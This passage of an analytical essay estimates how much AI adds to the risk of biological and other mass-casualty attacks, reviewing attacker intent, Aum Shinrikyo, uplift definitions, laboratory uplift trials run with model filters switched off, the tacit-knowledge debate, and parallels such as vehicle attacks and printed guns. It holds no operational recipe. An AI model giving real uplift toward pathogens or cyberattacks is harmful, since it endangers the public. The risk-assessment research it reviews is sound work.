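Jenkins later revised the claim, writing in *The New Age of Terrorism* that many terrorists wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. His former RAND colleague Bruce Hoffman had challenged the original claim almost 20 years after Jenkins made it, as Miller recounts, and rising death tolls supported the challenge. The worst attacks killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s, and thousands on September 11, 2001. Jenkins gave several reasons why the old restraint had weakened. Long conflicts brutalised the people in them, and the more squeamish members left their groups. As terrorism became commonplace, groups had to kill more people to make the headlines. Religious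 fanaticism and ethnic hatred also replaced political programmes in which public sympathy mattered.

The revision is more limited than it may seem. Jenkins also wrote that some terrorists still did less than they could, and that even the most fanatical jihadists argued over how many Muslim deaths were acceptable. The tenfold growth he described almost every decade has not continued, and September 11 is still the deadliest terrorist attack a quarter of a century later. Wanting to kill thousands of enemies is also quite different from wanting to start something whose victims nobody can choose.

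A contagious disease would endanger the attacker's own side. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State both directed their scientists towards weapons that aren't contagious, such as anthrax and chemical agents. The danger to their own side probably deters people who act alone less, because they have fewer allies to protect. It should continue to deter groups with a constituency however much easier technology makes contagious weapons to produce, because the weapons would be no less dangerous to the group's supporters.

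Attackers also tend to prefer methods they know. Jenkins observed that many frightening scenarios lose their appeal when analysts play terrorists and have to plan an operation, and he suspected that real groups go through something similar. They may consider many kinds of attack but keep returning to common ones, such as vehicle attacks. People acting alone typically choose even simpler plots. Righetti, citing the official inquiry into September 11, notes that al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan to use several aircraft at once because of its scale and complexity. They then approved it, so groups can overcome their caution about new methods, and easier tools could also weaken that caution.

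### Ideologies that could favour killing everyone

These restraints depend on the attacker wanting something from the survivors. In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres considered who might attack without wanting anything from them. This excludes most terrorists and states. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not govern Northern Ireland if it were destroyed. Torres names four kinds of people who remain: apocalyptic believers who think the world must be destroyed to be saved, environmental extremists who want to rid the planet of humans, people who want to kill as many others as possible before they die, and some negative utilitarians.

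Negative utilitarians hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this seems to recommend killing everyone painlessly, which most readers have taken as a reason to reject the view. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) reports that no violent group has adopted it. For a negative utilitarian who wanted to kill everyone, smaller attacks would defeat the purpose by adding to the suffering. Torres therefore expects some people to become dangerous only once world-destroying weapons are widely available. Such people would not appear in any record of past violence, so an estimate of intent based on past bombers or assassins would miss them.

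Torres points out in *Agential Risks* (2016) that someone who wishes for human extinction must accept their own death and want everyone else's. Torres found no notable group that combined the two. Heaven's Gate, an American cult, killed 39 of its own members in 1997 and nobody else. Other sects have looked forward to the deaths of unbelievers but expected to survive themselves. The categories are not very firm, however. *Agential Risks* lists Islamic State among movements that want almost everyone to die, whereas the shorter article from the same year says that destroying the world would frustrate its plans to rule the Middle East.

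Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later sorted such people by their goals as well as their motives. Some want to kill a large part of humanity, others want to destroy civilisation or set off a final war, and only some want extinction. Kaczynski, for example, wanted industrial society to collapse but people to survive. These goals affect which weapons would appeal to them.

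The evidence that any of these people would act is mostly conjecture. Torres argues that the two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button. Even if that is right, pressing a button takes no work, so the example is little help in judging who would spend months learning a difficult craft. Extreme beliefs are also weak evidence that someone would act. In a 2010 poll that Torres cites, 41% of Americans thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and almost none of them have tried to hasten the end of the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider only the activist strain of such faiths dangerous, because other believers are content to wait. Some people who want humanity to disappear, such as members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, reject violence.

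Like Bostrom, Kallenborn and Ackerman expect human variety to produce a few individuals who want to destroy humanity. But doing so would at present be much harder for one person than for a team, and a team usually needs a shared ideology. Ideologies that could unite a group around this goal are far rarer than individuals who hold it. Partly for this reason, they rate the danger as extremely low in the near to medium term. A tool that let one person do the work of five would remove the protection that comes from needing a team, even if it made nobody more hateful.

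### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo is the strongest known case of a group that wanted mass death and had the money to pursue it. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe he had to bring about the apocalypse himself. After he failed to win a seat in Japan's parliament, the cult turned to violence. It expected a third world war that its followers, and others with good karma, would survive. Its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 12 to 14 people, depending on the source, and injured many more.

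For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed key members of the cult, some of them on death row, to study why its weapons programmes struggled so much. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the failed biological programme a key data point because there are so few others. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the research, thought the cult's experience showed that biological weapons are less accessible to terrorists than chemical ones. He said that growing bacteria takes a practical feel for the work, while a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

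Aum still wanted to kill after its biological weapons efforts failed, but the case is a weak basis for estimating how often such intent arises. Hadshar counts Aum as the only strong example of an organisation that would have chosen a pandemic agent if it could, and the other six as "maybes". One group in half a century could mean that such groups form about once in a lifetime, or several times as often. Because Aum was a large organisation, it is also weak evidence of how often a person acting alone would form the same intent.

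The anthrax letters of 2001 are nearly the reverse of the Aum case. The FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher with the expertise that Aum lacked. He died before he could stand trial, and the case against him remains an allegation. Righetti describes his suspected motive as winning political support for his own vaccine research. A frightening attack was enough for that, so he had no reason to want an epidemic. If the FBI was right, Ivins had both the skill and the willingness to kill, and his profession gave him a motive, but he had no wish to kill on a vast scale.

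If the case counts as one attacker among 150,000 laboratory-trained biology PhDs over 25 years, or 3.75 million person-years, the rough rate is 0.27 per million people a year, very close to Righetti's 0.3. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single event gives a 90% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 1.3 per million, and because Ivins, if guilty, was not trying to start an epidemic. Choosing the population after learning who the suspect was also inflates the rate.

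### Whether skill and malice exclude each other

In Righetti's figures, biology PhDs are ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt an epidemic. This need not contradict Amodei's argument that ability and motive seldom coincide, because Amodei is writing about the wish to kill, while Righetti's rate also depends on the choice of a particular method. Righetti gives two reasons for the higher rate, neither of which concerns how much a person hates others. PhDs are more aware that the option exists, and they have a better chance of success. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance.

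Both can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in a given year, 10 in a million biology PhDs and 100 in a million people without a science degree form a wish to kill strangers. Suppose also that 3% of those PhDs would try to do it with disease, because they know the subject, but only 0.01% of the others would.

PhDs: 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 attempts per million a year

Others: 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 attempts per million a year

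These results match Righetti's rates for the two groups, although the example assumes PhDs are a tenth as likely as the others to want to kill on a large scale. If a tool made disease as natural a choice for the others as it is for the PhDs, their rate would rise from 0.01 to 3 per million, ten times the PhDs' rate. If they kept to guns and vehicles, it would stay at 0.01. The danger from newcomers therefore depends less on how malicious they are than on whether they would change their method, and there is very little evidence about that. Righetti's adjustment, which doubles intent among the less trained, is near the cautious end of this range.

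Research on engineers also complicates Amodei's picture. In *Engineers of jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog studied a sample of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 178 whose university subject was known, 78 (44%) had studied engineering, compared with about 18% of male students in the countries concerned. An engineering student was about two and a half times as likely as the average male student to end up in such a group, though the chance was still very small.

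Technical training evidently doesn't keep people out of violent movements. But there is no sign that these groups recruited engineers for their skills, and most of their attacks needed little expertise. The more likely explanations are a mindset that favours strict order and the frustrated career hopes of engineers in many Islamic countries. Left-wing extremist groups had almost no engineers, which suggests that the link is with a type of ideology and not with violence in general. If disappointed careers are part of the cause, that supports Amodei's point that having a lot to lose restrains people. It also suggests that the restraint comes from the career rather than the knowledge, and that it would weaken wherever many trained people can't find suitable work.

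Jihadists in Western countries showed yet another pattern. Of 265 people involved in plots there, only 33 had a known university background, and many came from poorer families. Education is linked to more violence in some countries and movements and to less in others, so no single correlation between skill and malice applies to all newcomers.

A tool that helps only people who already have a science degree would add newcomers who, on Righetti's figures, are a tenth as likely as PhDs to intend harm. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. They thought a disgruntled virology researcher with AI would be more likely to succeed than an untrained person who wanted to do harm. A tool that anyone could use would also reach the loners Amodei fears, who may be more violent but have so far shown little interest in disease.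 Many members of organised movements have technical training and a proven willingness to kill, but an epidemic would endanger their constituents and allies.

These rates of intent could all change after a first successful attack. People are reluctant to use disease as a weapon largely because it is hard and untried, and a widely reported attack would weaken both reasons among people who had never considered it before.

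## How much a new tool adds to what an attacker could already do

Anyone who wants to cause an epidemic can already use the internet, textbooks and older AI models. A new tool makes that person more dangerous only if it adds something to them. Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success that a new tool causes, compared with the best tools already available:

**uplift = chance of success with the new tool − chance of success without it**

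Researchers often report uplift as a ratio instead, which can give a very different impression. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 1% is tenfold but adds fewer than one success per hundred attempts, while a rise from 40% to 50% is 1.25-fold and adds ten. The number of extra successful attacks depends on the difference between the two rates, multiplied by the number of attempts.

People also use "uplift" to mean different things, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out. RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute applies the term to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for one model's gain over an earlier model, with no human in the comparison. Two organisations can therefore report different uplift for the same model without disagreeing about the facts.

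Marginal risk is the risk to society that a technology adds beyond what existing technologies already pose, whereas uplift concerns a single actor. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the usual version of the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, during a debate about open AI models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. They objected to warnings based only on what a model could do. For example, an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can public websites.

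Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and lists the defences that already limit it. The analyst then looks for evidence that the models add to that risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and sets out the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that the studies had not shown open models to increase the risks, not that the risks were small.

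They also assessed two cases. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in the automatic detection of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models let people without editing skills make such images and nobody can withdraw a model once others have copied it. The judgement about software soon became outdated. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe models that increasingly help to find and exploit flaws, and the first real cases of misuse.

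### Choosing the comparison

An estimate of uplift depends heavily on what the attacker would otherwise use. Suppose a lone actor has a 1% chance of success with the internet alone, 4% with last year's AI models and 5% with a new one. The new model raises the chance of success by four percentage points compared with the internet alone, but by only one compared with last year's models. A company deciding whether to release the new model needs the one-point figure if attackers can still get the older models. A government that wants to know how much AI has changed the danger needs the four-point figure.

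Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a gradual change. If ten releases each add one point, no single release looks alarming, but together they add ten. A fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, avoids this problem, but the internet without AI is disappearing now that search engines put AI answers above their results.

A hired expert could give better advice than the internet or an older model, but not everyone can hire one. A state can employ specialists, so AI may add little to what it can already do. A lone actor who asked a virologist for help would have to invent a convincing reason or risk a call to the police. Because that person has no realistic access to an expert, it is fairer to compare the AI with the internet or an older model.

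### Barriers in series

How much a tool appears to add also depends on the barriers it leaves in place. If an attempt must clear three independent steps, and an actor has a 10% chance at each, the chance of success is only 0.1%. If better tools then raise the chance at each step to 90%, one step at a time, the chance of success rises to 0.9%, then 8.1%, then 72.9%.

| Steps raised from 10% to 90% | Chance of success | Points added by the latest improvement |
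|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | – |
| One | 0.9% | 0.8 |
| Two | 8.1% | 7.2 |
| All three | 73% | 65 |

Each improvement multiplies the chance of success by nine, but the last one adds about 80 times as many percentage points as the first. A tool can therefore look harmless for a long time before another ninefold improvement makes success likely. Small gains at every step of an attack also compound. If an attack has three steps, doubling the chance of completing each one from 10% to 20% makes overall success eight times as likely.

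An experiment can easily miss a tool's early progress. If 77 people tried the whole sequence with a tool that had solved one step, there would be about an even chance that nobody succeeded and the researchers saw no effect. If they tested only the improved step, about 69 people would pass, compared with 8 without the tool. Trials that measure only the final outcome may therefore give little warning. Testing single steps can reveal the improvement, but it may also cause alarm about people who would fail at the next step.

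### The Active Site trial

The largest public laboratory experiment on this question took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran it, and Luca Righetti, who wrote the GovAI report, was one of its senior authors. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the design and the results. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

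The team recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked their access to AI tools as far as they could. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

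The tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI usually did better on individual tasks, according to the figures in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

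| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, meaning large enough that chance would rarely produce it. The difference for growing cells came closest, and it was significant among the people who attended nearly every session, of whom 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with AI was ahead at 21 of them. After seeing the results, they also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less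 likely, to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not enable novices to do this work reliably. It is much weaker evidence about how much AI changed the chance of finishing, because so few people in either group finished. For the core tasks together, the data are consistent with anything from a three-quarters fall in that chance to a 2.6-fold rise. A trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of finishing only about 36% of the time.

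The successes also came from the same few people. In the internet group, about 14 people assembled the DNA and about nine produced the virus. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, fewer than two people would have been expected to do both, but five did. In the AI group, about two were expected to do both and at least four did. It is therefore a mistake to treat the steps as independent, because someone who is good at one kind of laboratory work tends to be good at others. The average novice may also be a poor guide to the threat, since a determined attacker with unusual ability could be in the small group that finishes.

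Most forecasters had expected AI to help more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, and virologists 30% and 40%. The virologists were furthest off for both groups, perhaps because people with years of experience forget how hard the work is for a beginner.

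These forecasts mainly overestimated how many people would finish. The forecast rise from 12% to 27% is a factor of 2.25, which is within the trial's range for the ratio. But only four of 77 people succeeded, which would be very surprising if the true rate were 27%, since about 21 would then be expected to succeed.

The trial could overstate the real danger because the staff supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to find, and because the tasks were simpler than the real ones and did not have to fit together into a single project. It could also understate the danger, because an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and might learn to use AI better. One of the trial's researchers makes this last point in an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The results depended on both what the models could do and how well novices used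 them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more practice would have helped.

### How much of the failure was bad advice

An obvious explanation for these results is that the models supplied enough knowledge but the novices lacked the manual skill to apply it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation using the participants' laboratory notebooks and transcripts of their conversations with AI. The team came from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. They concentrated on assembling DNA, the one task at which the AI group had done slightly worse.

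That task began with planning that needed only a computer, and mistakes in planning accounted for some of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill. In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, 56 of them requested the right ones, and 12 of those succeeded, or 21%. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had a plan that could have worked in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench was 12 out of 29, or 41%.

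The models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and handle badly worded questions much better. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded in the laboratory, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The 32% figure is probably too high, since people who recognized the bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work.

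Even perfect advice on this one task would have had a limited effect on the whole sequence. Only 18% of the AI group produced the virus, so no more than 18% could have completed all three core tasks, though that would still be more than three times the actual rate. Newer models may help with the other tasks too, but we can't tell how much from their better answers alone. Measuring that would require another laboratory trial.

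The forecasters had predicted the outcome of such a repeat before the reanalysis. Once they knew the 2025 results, their median forecast for an AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts make most sense if hands-on skill is the main barrier and improves slowly. If much of the failure came from mistakes that models no longer make, 7% looks too low.

### Easier tasks, tasks on a screen and hacking

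A much smaller pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory produced a result more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to carry out a common, harmless procedure with bacteria over three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. Three of these five succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time.

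After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports that three of the five without AI succeeded, but it describes only two successes, one at the first attempt and one at the second. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so neither figure measures what people could do alone.

The Los Alamos team found that their procedure was too easy to separate the groups well, so they recommend tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI. The Active Site trial shows the drawback. When almost nobody succeeds in either group, a trial needs very many participants to detect anything short of a dramatic effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept this and would rather collect detailed observations at each stage than aim for statistical significance. Those observations help explain why people fail, but they give a government little idea of how much the risk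 has grown.

AI helps much more when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 typically did one task each, in a single condition. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold.

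Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four test sets with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which made them easier to beat. AI working alone often did better than the novices who used it. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while the novices with AI scored 0.25. People who learned to use the models better could therefore gain more than these novices did, even if the models didn't improve.

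The exception among the eight test sets was a long virology exercise, on which novices scored 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. Everyone had received the central scientific paper on the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of what AI could have added. If they are right, much of AI's benefit on the other test sets came from finding and explaining published knowledge. That helps a novice, but it would add little for someone who already knew which paper to read.

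Zhang's study and the Active Site trial used models from about the same period, so differences between the models can't explain much of the gap between 3.4-fold and 1.4-fold. The participants and the scoring also differed, so the gap is hard to interpret exactly, but it suggests that scores on biology tests overstate how much AI helps a beginner in the lab.

A newer trial, on cyberattacks rather than biology, also found that AI helped with single steps but had little effect on the end result. RAND ran it for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, with 157 people attempting simulated attacks. Aguirre and colleagues found few statistically significant gains in completing any of three full attacks, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without AI. AI raised completion of the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and five points among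 people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most at the start, where AI seems to have given them basic skills or the motivation to continue. If early help also keeps real attackers from giving up, it could increase both the number of serious attempts and the chance that each one succeeds.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Biology's dependence on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, could explain the gap between screen and laboratory. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied state weapons programmes and Aum Shinrikyo, and argued that money, materials and written instructions had not been enough. Programmes also needed experienced people who worked together for years, and secrecy made it harder for them to share what they knew. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel argued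 that American threat assessments paid too much attention to the spread of materials and techniques, and neglected the skills and working relationships that make an experiment succeed in one laboratory and fail in another. Vogel later sat on the Active Site trial's advisory board.

If this is right, an AI that writes excellent instructions removes only the easier part of the skill barrier. Some details of the trials fit that view. Both groups at Active Site named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. An early version of the Los Alamos study used a model that could see and speak, and it gave people confident instructions to press a red button on machines that had none.

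Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply on behalf of SecureBio that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure correctly and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier, but they think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which teenagers and amateurs regularly acquire.

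Much of the disagreement is about what an attacker would need to do. State programmes usually wanted reliable weapons in quantity, which took more expertise than a single success would. A lone actor may therefore face less difficulty than those programmes did. But the claim that foundational skills are enough would be hard to support in public without describing the method, so outsiders have little chance to check it.

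The Active Site results partly support each side. More than half of the novices learned to grow cells without any AI, although the researchers had expected the task to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. Among the people with AI who had a workable plan for assembling DNA, 41% carried it out within eight weeks. Hands-on skill was evidently a weaker barrier there than it had first seemed. But only 12% of the internet group produced a virus that is easier to make than many others, and over 90% of both groups failed to complete the sequence.

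Jia and colleagues show that some of these skills can be learned. But a skill that takes months to learn can still stop most would-be attackers, since by Righetti's estimates few persist that long. Tacit knowledge may be a barrier mainly because it takes time to acquire, so an AI that answers questions at every setback could weaken that barrier even if it didn't teach the hands-on skills themselves.

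Laboratory automation could avoid part of the problem, since a person has less to learn when a machine does the handling. In the work behind *LabApprentice* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments and operated the bench. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-6.2 models of how much of a laboratory workflow a model can carry out alone. The test used harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, so the model did not have to deal with spilled liquid or a contaminated sample.

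Automation would replace one barrier for an attacker with another. Robots cost money, and anyone who rents time on them has to send instructions to a company that can inspect those instructions. Attackers would benefit on balance if many people owned cheap machines, or if companies ran orders without checking them. Automation would also weaken the argument from history, because people in past weapons programmes had to do nearly everything by hand.

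### Experts and novices

Most of these trials recruited novices, but an expert might gain more from the same tool. An expert knows what to ask, notices when an answer is wrong and may lack only one or two skills.

The evidence on whether experts or novices gain more is thin and mixed. In a 2024 OpenAI study, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about making a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In RAND's cyber trial, the novices seemed to gain more, at least on the one attack that many people could finish, perhaps because the technical participants already knew much of what AI told them. Prior knowledge is less likely to be enough in biology, where even experts may lack practice with a particular method.

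How much a tool adds may change over time, because an attacker must succeed at every step, and help with one step adds more when the others are likely to succeed. Suppose an expert has a 90% chance at two of three steps and a 10% chance at the third, while a novice has a 10% chance at each. A tool that raises the chance at the third step to 90% takes the expert's overall chance from 8.1% to 73%, but the novice's only from 0.1% to 0.9%. The expert gains about 80 times as much, so novices would have to make about 80 times as many attempts as experts for the tool to add the same danger through them.

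Righetti's rates of intent suggest that they would fall somewhat short of that. The rates give about 0.045 attempts a year by 150,000 laboratory-trained biology PhDs, and about 2.5 a year, or 56 times as many, by 20 million science graduates and 190 million other adults combined. The tool would then add about 0.029 successful attacks a year from the PhDs and 0.020 from the others. These are not forecasts, because the rates are probably too high and the chances of success are invented. But they show that the two groups can add about equally to the risk even when one is more than a thousand times larger.

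Now suppose that a later tool raises novices' chance of success to 90% at each of the three steps. It would add about 1.8 successful attacks a year by novices, about 60 times as many as the first tool added by experts. Help to experts is therefore likely to matter more, or at least to come earlier, while several barriers still stop novices. Once those barriers fall, help to novices would add more attacks because there are many more of them, unless hardly any want to use disease as a weapon. A government that waited for trials to show large uplift among novices would miss the earlier danger from experts and have little time to prepare for the later one from novices.

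METR's essay therefore calls for pilot trials with experts now. These will be harder to run than the Active Site trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of concentrated work. Four new leading models came out during that trial's eight weeks of laboratory sessions alone. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and they differ more from one another, so dividing them at random is less likely to produce comparable groups. Researchers can score a beginner against an established procedure, but they have no such procedure for a team that is trying something new, and a realistic test of such a team could itself produce dangerous knowledge.

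## What happened when other means of harm became easier

Laboratory trials measure how much a tool helps people who have already agreed to attempt a task, so they can't show whether more people would attempt a harmful act if it became easier. The best evidence on that comes from other kinds of harm, some of which became easier or harder over time and some of which were always easy. None of these histories is a controlled experiment, because something else was usually changing at the same time.

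### Vehicle attacks

Driving into a crowd takes no skill beyond driving, and most adults in rich countries have had access to a car for decades. Yet such attacks were rare until the 2010s, so access alone doesn't determine how often people commit them. *Democratization of terrorism*, a study of a global database, found 257 terrorist attacks involving some type of vehicle between 1970 and 2019, 183 of them from 2014 to 2019. The average rose from fewer than two a year to about 30. Better records may explain part of the increase, since police in 1975 might have missed a political motive that police today would look for, but they probably don't explain an eighteenfold rise.

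The increase came in two waves, according to *'I did my bit'* (Miller and Hayward, 2019), which covers 125 attacks between 1999 and 2017, regardless of motive. The first hit Israel and the West Bank and peaked in 2015. The second followed in Europe and North America. For 2017, the paper counts 32 attacks in Western cities, compared with 10 in Jerusalem and the West Bank.

In the deadliest vehicle attack, a man drove a truck through a crowd in Nice in July 2016 and killed 86 people. Another truck attack killed 12 at a Berlin Christmas market that December. *Into the Crowd* (Rodde and Olmstead, 2025) counts only terrorist vehicle attacks and finds 18 in the West between January 2014 and March 2025, seven of them in 2017. If such attacks had occurred at random at a constant rate of 1.6 a year, the chance of seven or more in any given year would have been about 1 in 750, so the cluster in 2017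 is unlikely to be a coincidence. The number fell again from 2018.

Successful vehicle attacks had more effect than calls to carry them out. An al-Qaeda magazine recommended the method in 2010, and an Islamic State spokesman did the same in September 2014. One of the group's supporters killed a Canadian soldier with a car a few weeks later, but there was no other terrorist vehicle attack in the West until January 2016. The surge came only after the attacks in Nice and Berlin. Rodde and Olmstead conclude that a deadly attack with heavy media coverage predicts further attacks better than a leader's appeal does.

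Miller and Hayward also give imitation a large role, drawing on the 19th-century French sociologist Gabriel Tarde, who explained much of social life that way. Their best evidence is how little the attackers had in common. In June 2017, sixteen days after Islamic State supporters drove a van into people on London Bridge, Darren Osborne copied the method of people whose cause he hated and drove a van into Muslims near a London mosque. He said it was revenge for London Bridge, and he had no history of violent extremism. A study they cite of 62 vehicle attacks in Israel and the West Bank by people acting alone found that only about nine of the attackers had taken part in terrorism before. Many had personal troubles that they presented as political.

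Factors other than imitation could also explain the wave. Islamic State was at its strongest in these years and inspired attacks of many kinds, so part of the wave probably happened because more people wanted to attack by any means. Tighter control of guns and explosives may have pushed some of them towards cars, although Miller and Hayward doubt that this explains the Israeli wave. New street barriers may have contributed to the later decline, but there are far too many crowded places to protect them all. Access to cars hardly changed, so all of these explanations concern what people wanted or what else they could use.

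Ease still mattered, because it allowed the idea to spread quickly. The September 11 attacks were far more famous than the Nice attack, yet nobody has repeated them. They required 19 hijackers and long preparation, and airlines soon locked their cockpit doors. Someone who saw the news from Nice could copy the attack within days. But most imitators did much less damage. The Counter Extremism Project's *Vehicles as Weapons of Terror* (2026) counts 12 dead and 67 wounded in that autumn's wave, and all 12 died in Berlin. Nice accounts for more than half of the 152 deaths in the 18 attacks Rodde and Olmstead examined, and the other 17 attacks killed an average of about four people each.

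### Printed firearms

In 2013 the American activist Cody Wilson published the design of a 3D-printed handgun. People downloaded it about 100,000 times in two days, before the US State Department had it taken down. Many countries make it very hard to buy a gun, so printed guns removed a barrier that vehicle attackers never faced. Even so, few known killings have involved printed guns.

Police find many more 3D-printed guns than they used to. Everytown for Gun Safety, an American campaign group, collected figures from 20 US cities and found that police recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and more than 300 in 2024. The total is still small compared with the roughly 27,000 apparently homemade guns that American police forces asked the federal firearms agency to trace in 2023, most of them probably made from kits. Some of the growth in seizures may come from officers learning to recognise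 printed guns, or from buyers switching to printing after a 2022 federal rule tightened controls on kits.

Nobody has a reliable national count of killings with printed guns, so the evidence is mainly individual cases. In 2019, a far-right attacker in Halle, Germany, killed two people with home-made weapons. The weapons jammed repeatedly, and some had printed parts. Police said the man accused of shooting the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in New York in December 2024 was carrying a partly printed pistol when he was arrested. The gun used to kill Japan's former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 was also home-made, but not printed.

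Interest in printed guns clearly exceeds their use. Euro Security's *New report* describes significant interest among right-wing extremists, especially younger ones, but only two right-wing terrorist attacks were recorded in the European Union in 2023, and both were foiled. This is probably because violent people have good alternatives. Most Americans who want to shoot somebody can get an ordinary gun that works better, and a European without one can use a knife or a car. Printing matters more to people who specifically need guns and can't buy them, such as the rebels in Myanmar who printed them after the 2021 military coup.

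### Suicide and small obstacles

Suicides in England and Wales fell as a common method became harder to use. Until the 1960s, most British homes used poisonous gas made from coal. Suppliers then replaced it in stages with safer gas, for economic reasons. Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew, in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988), report that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. Gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

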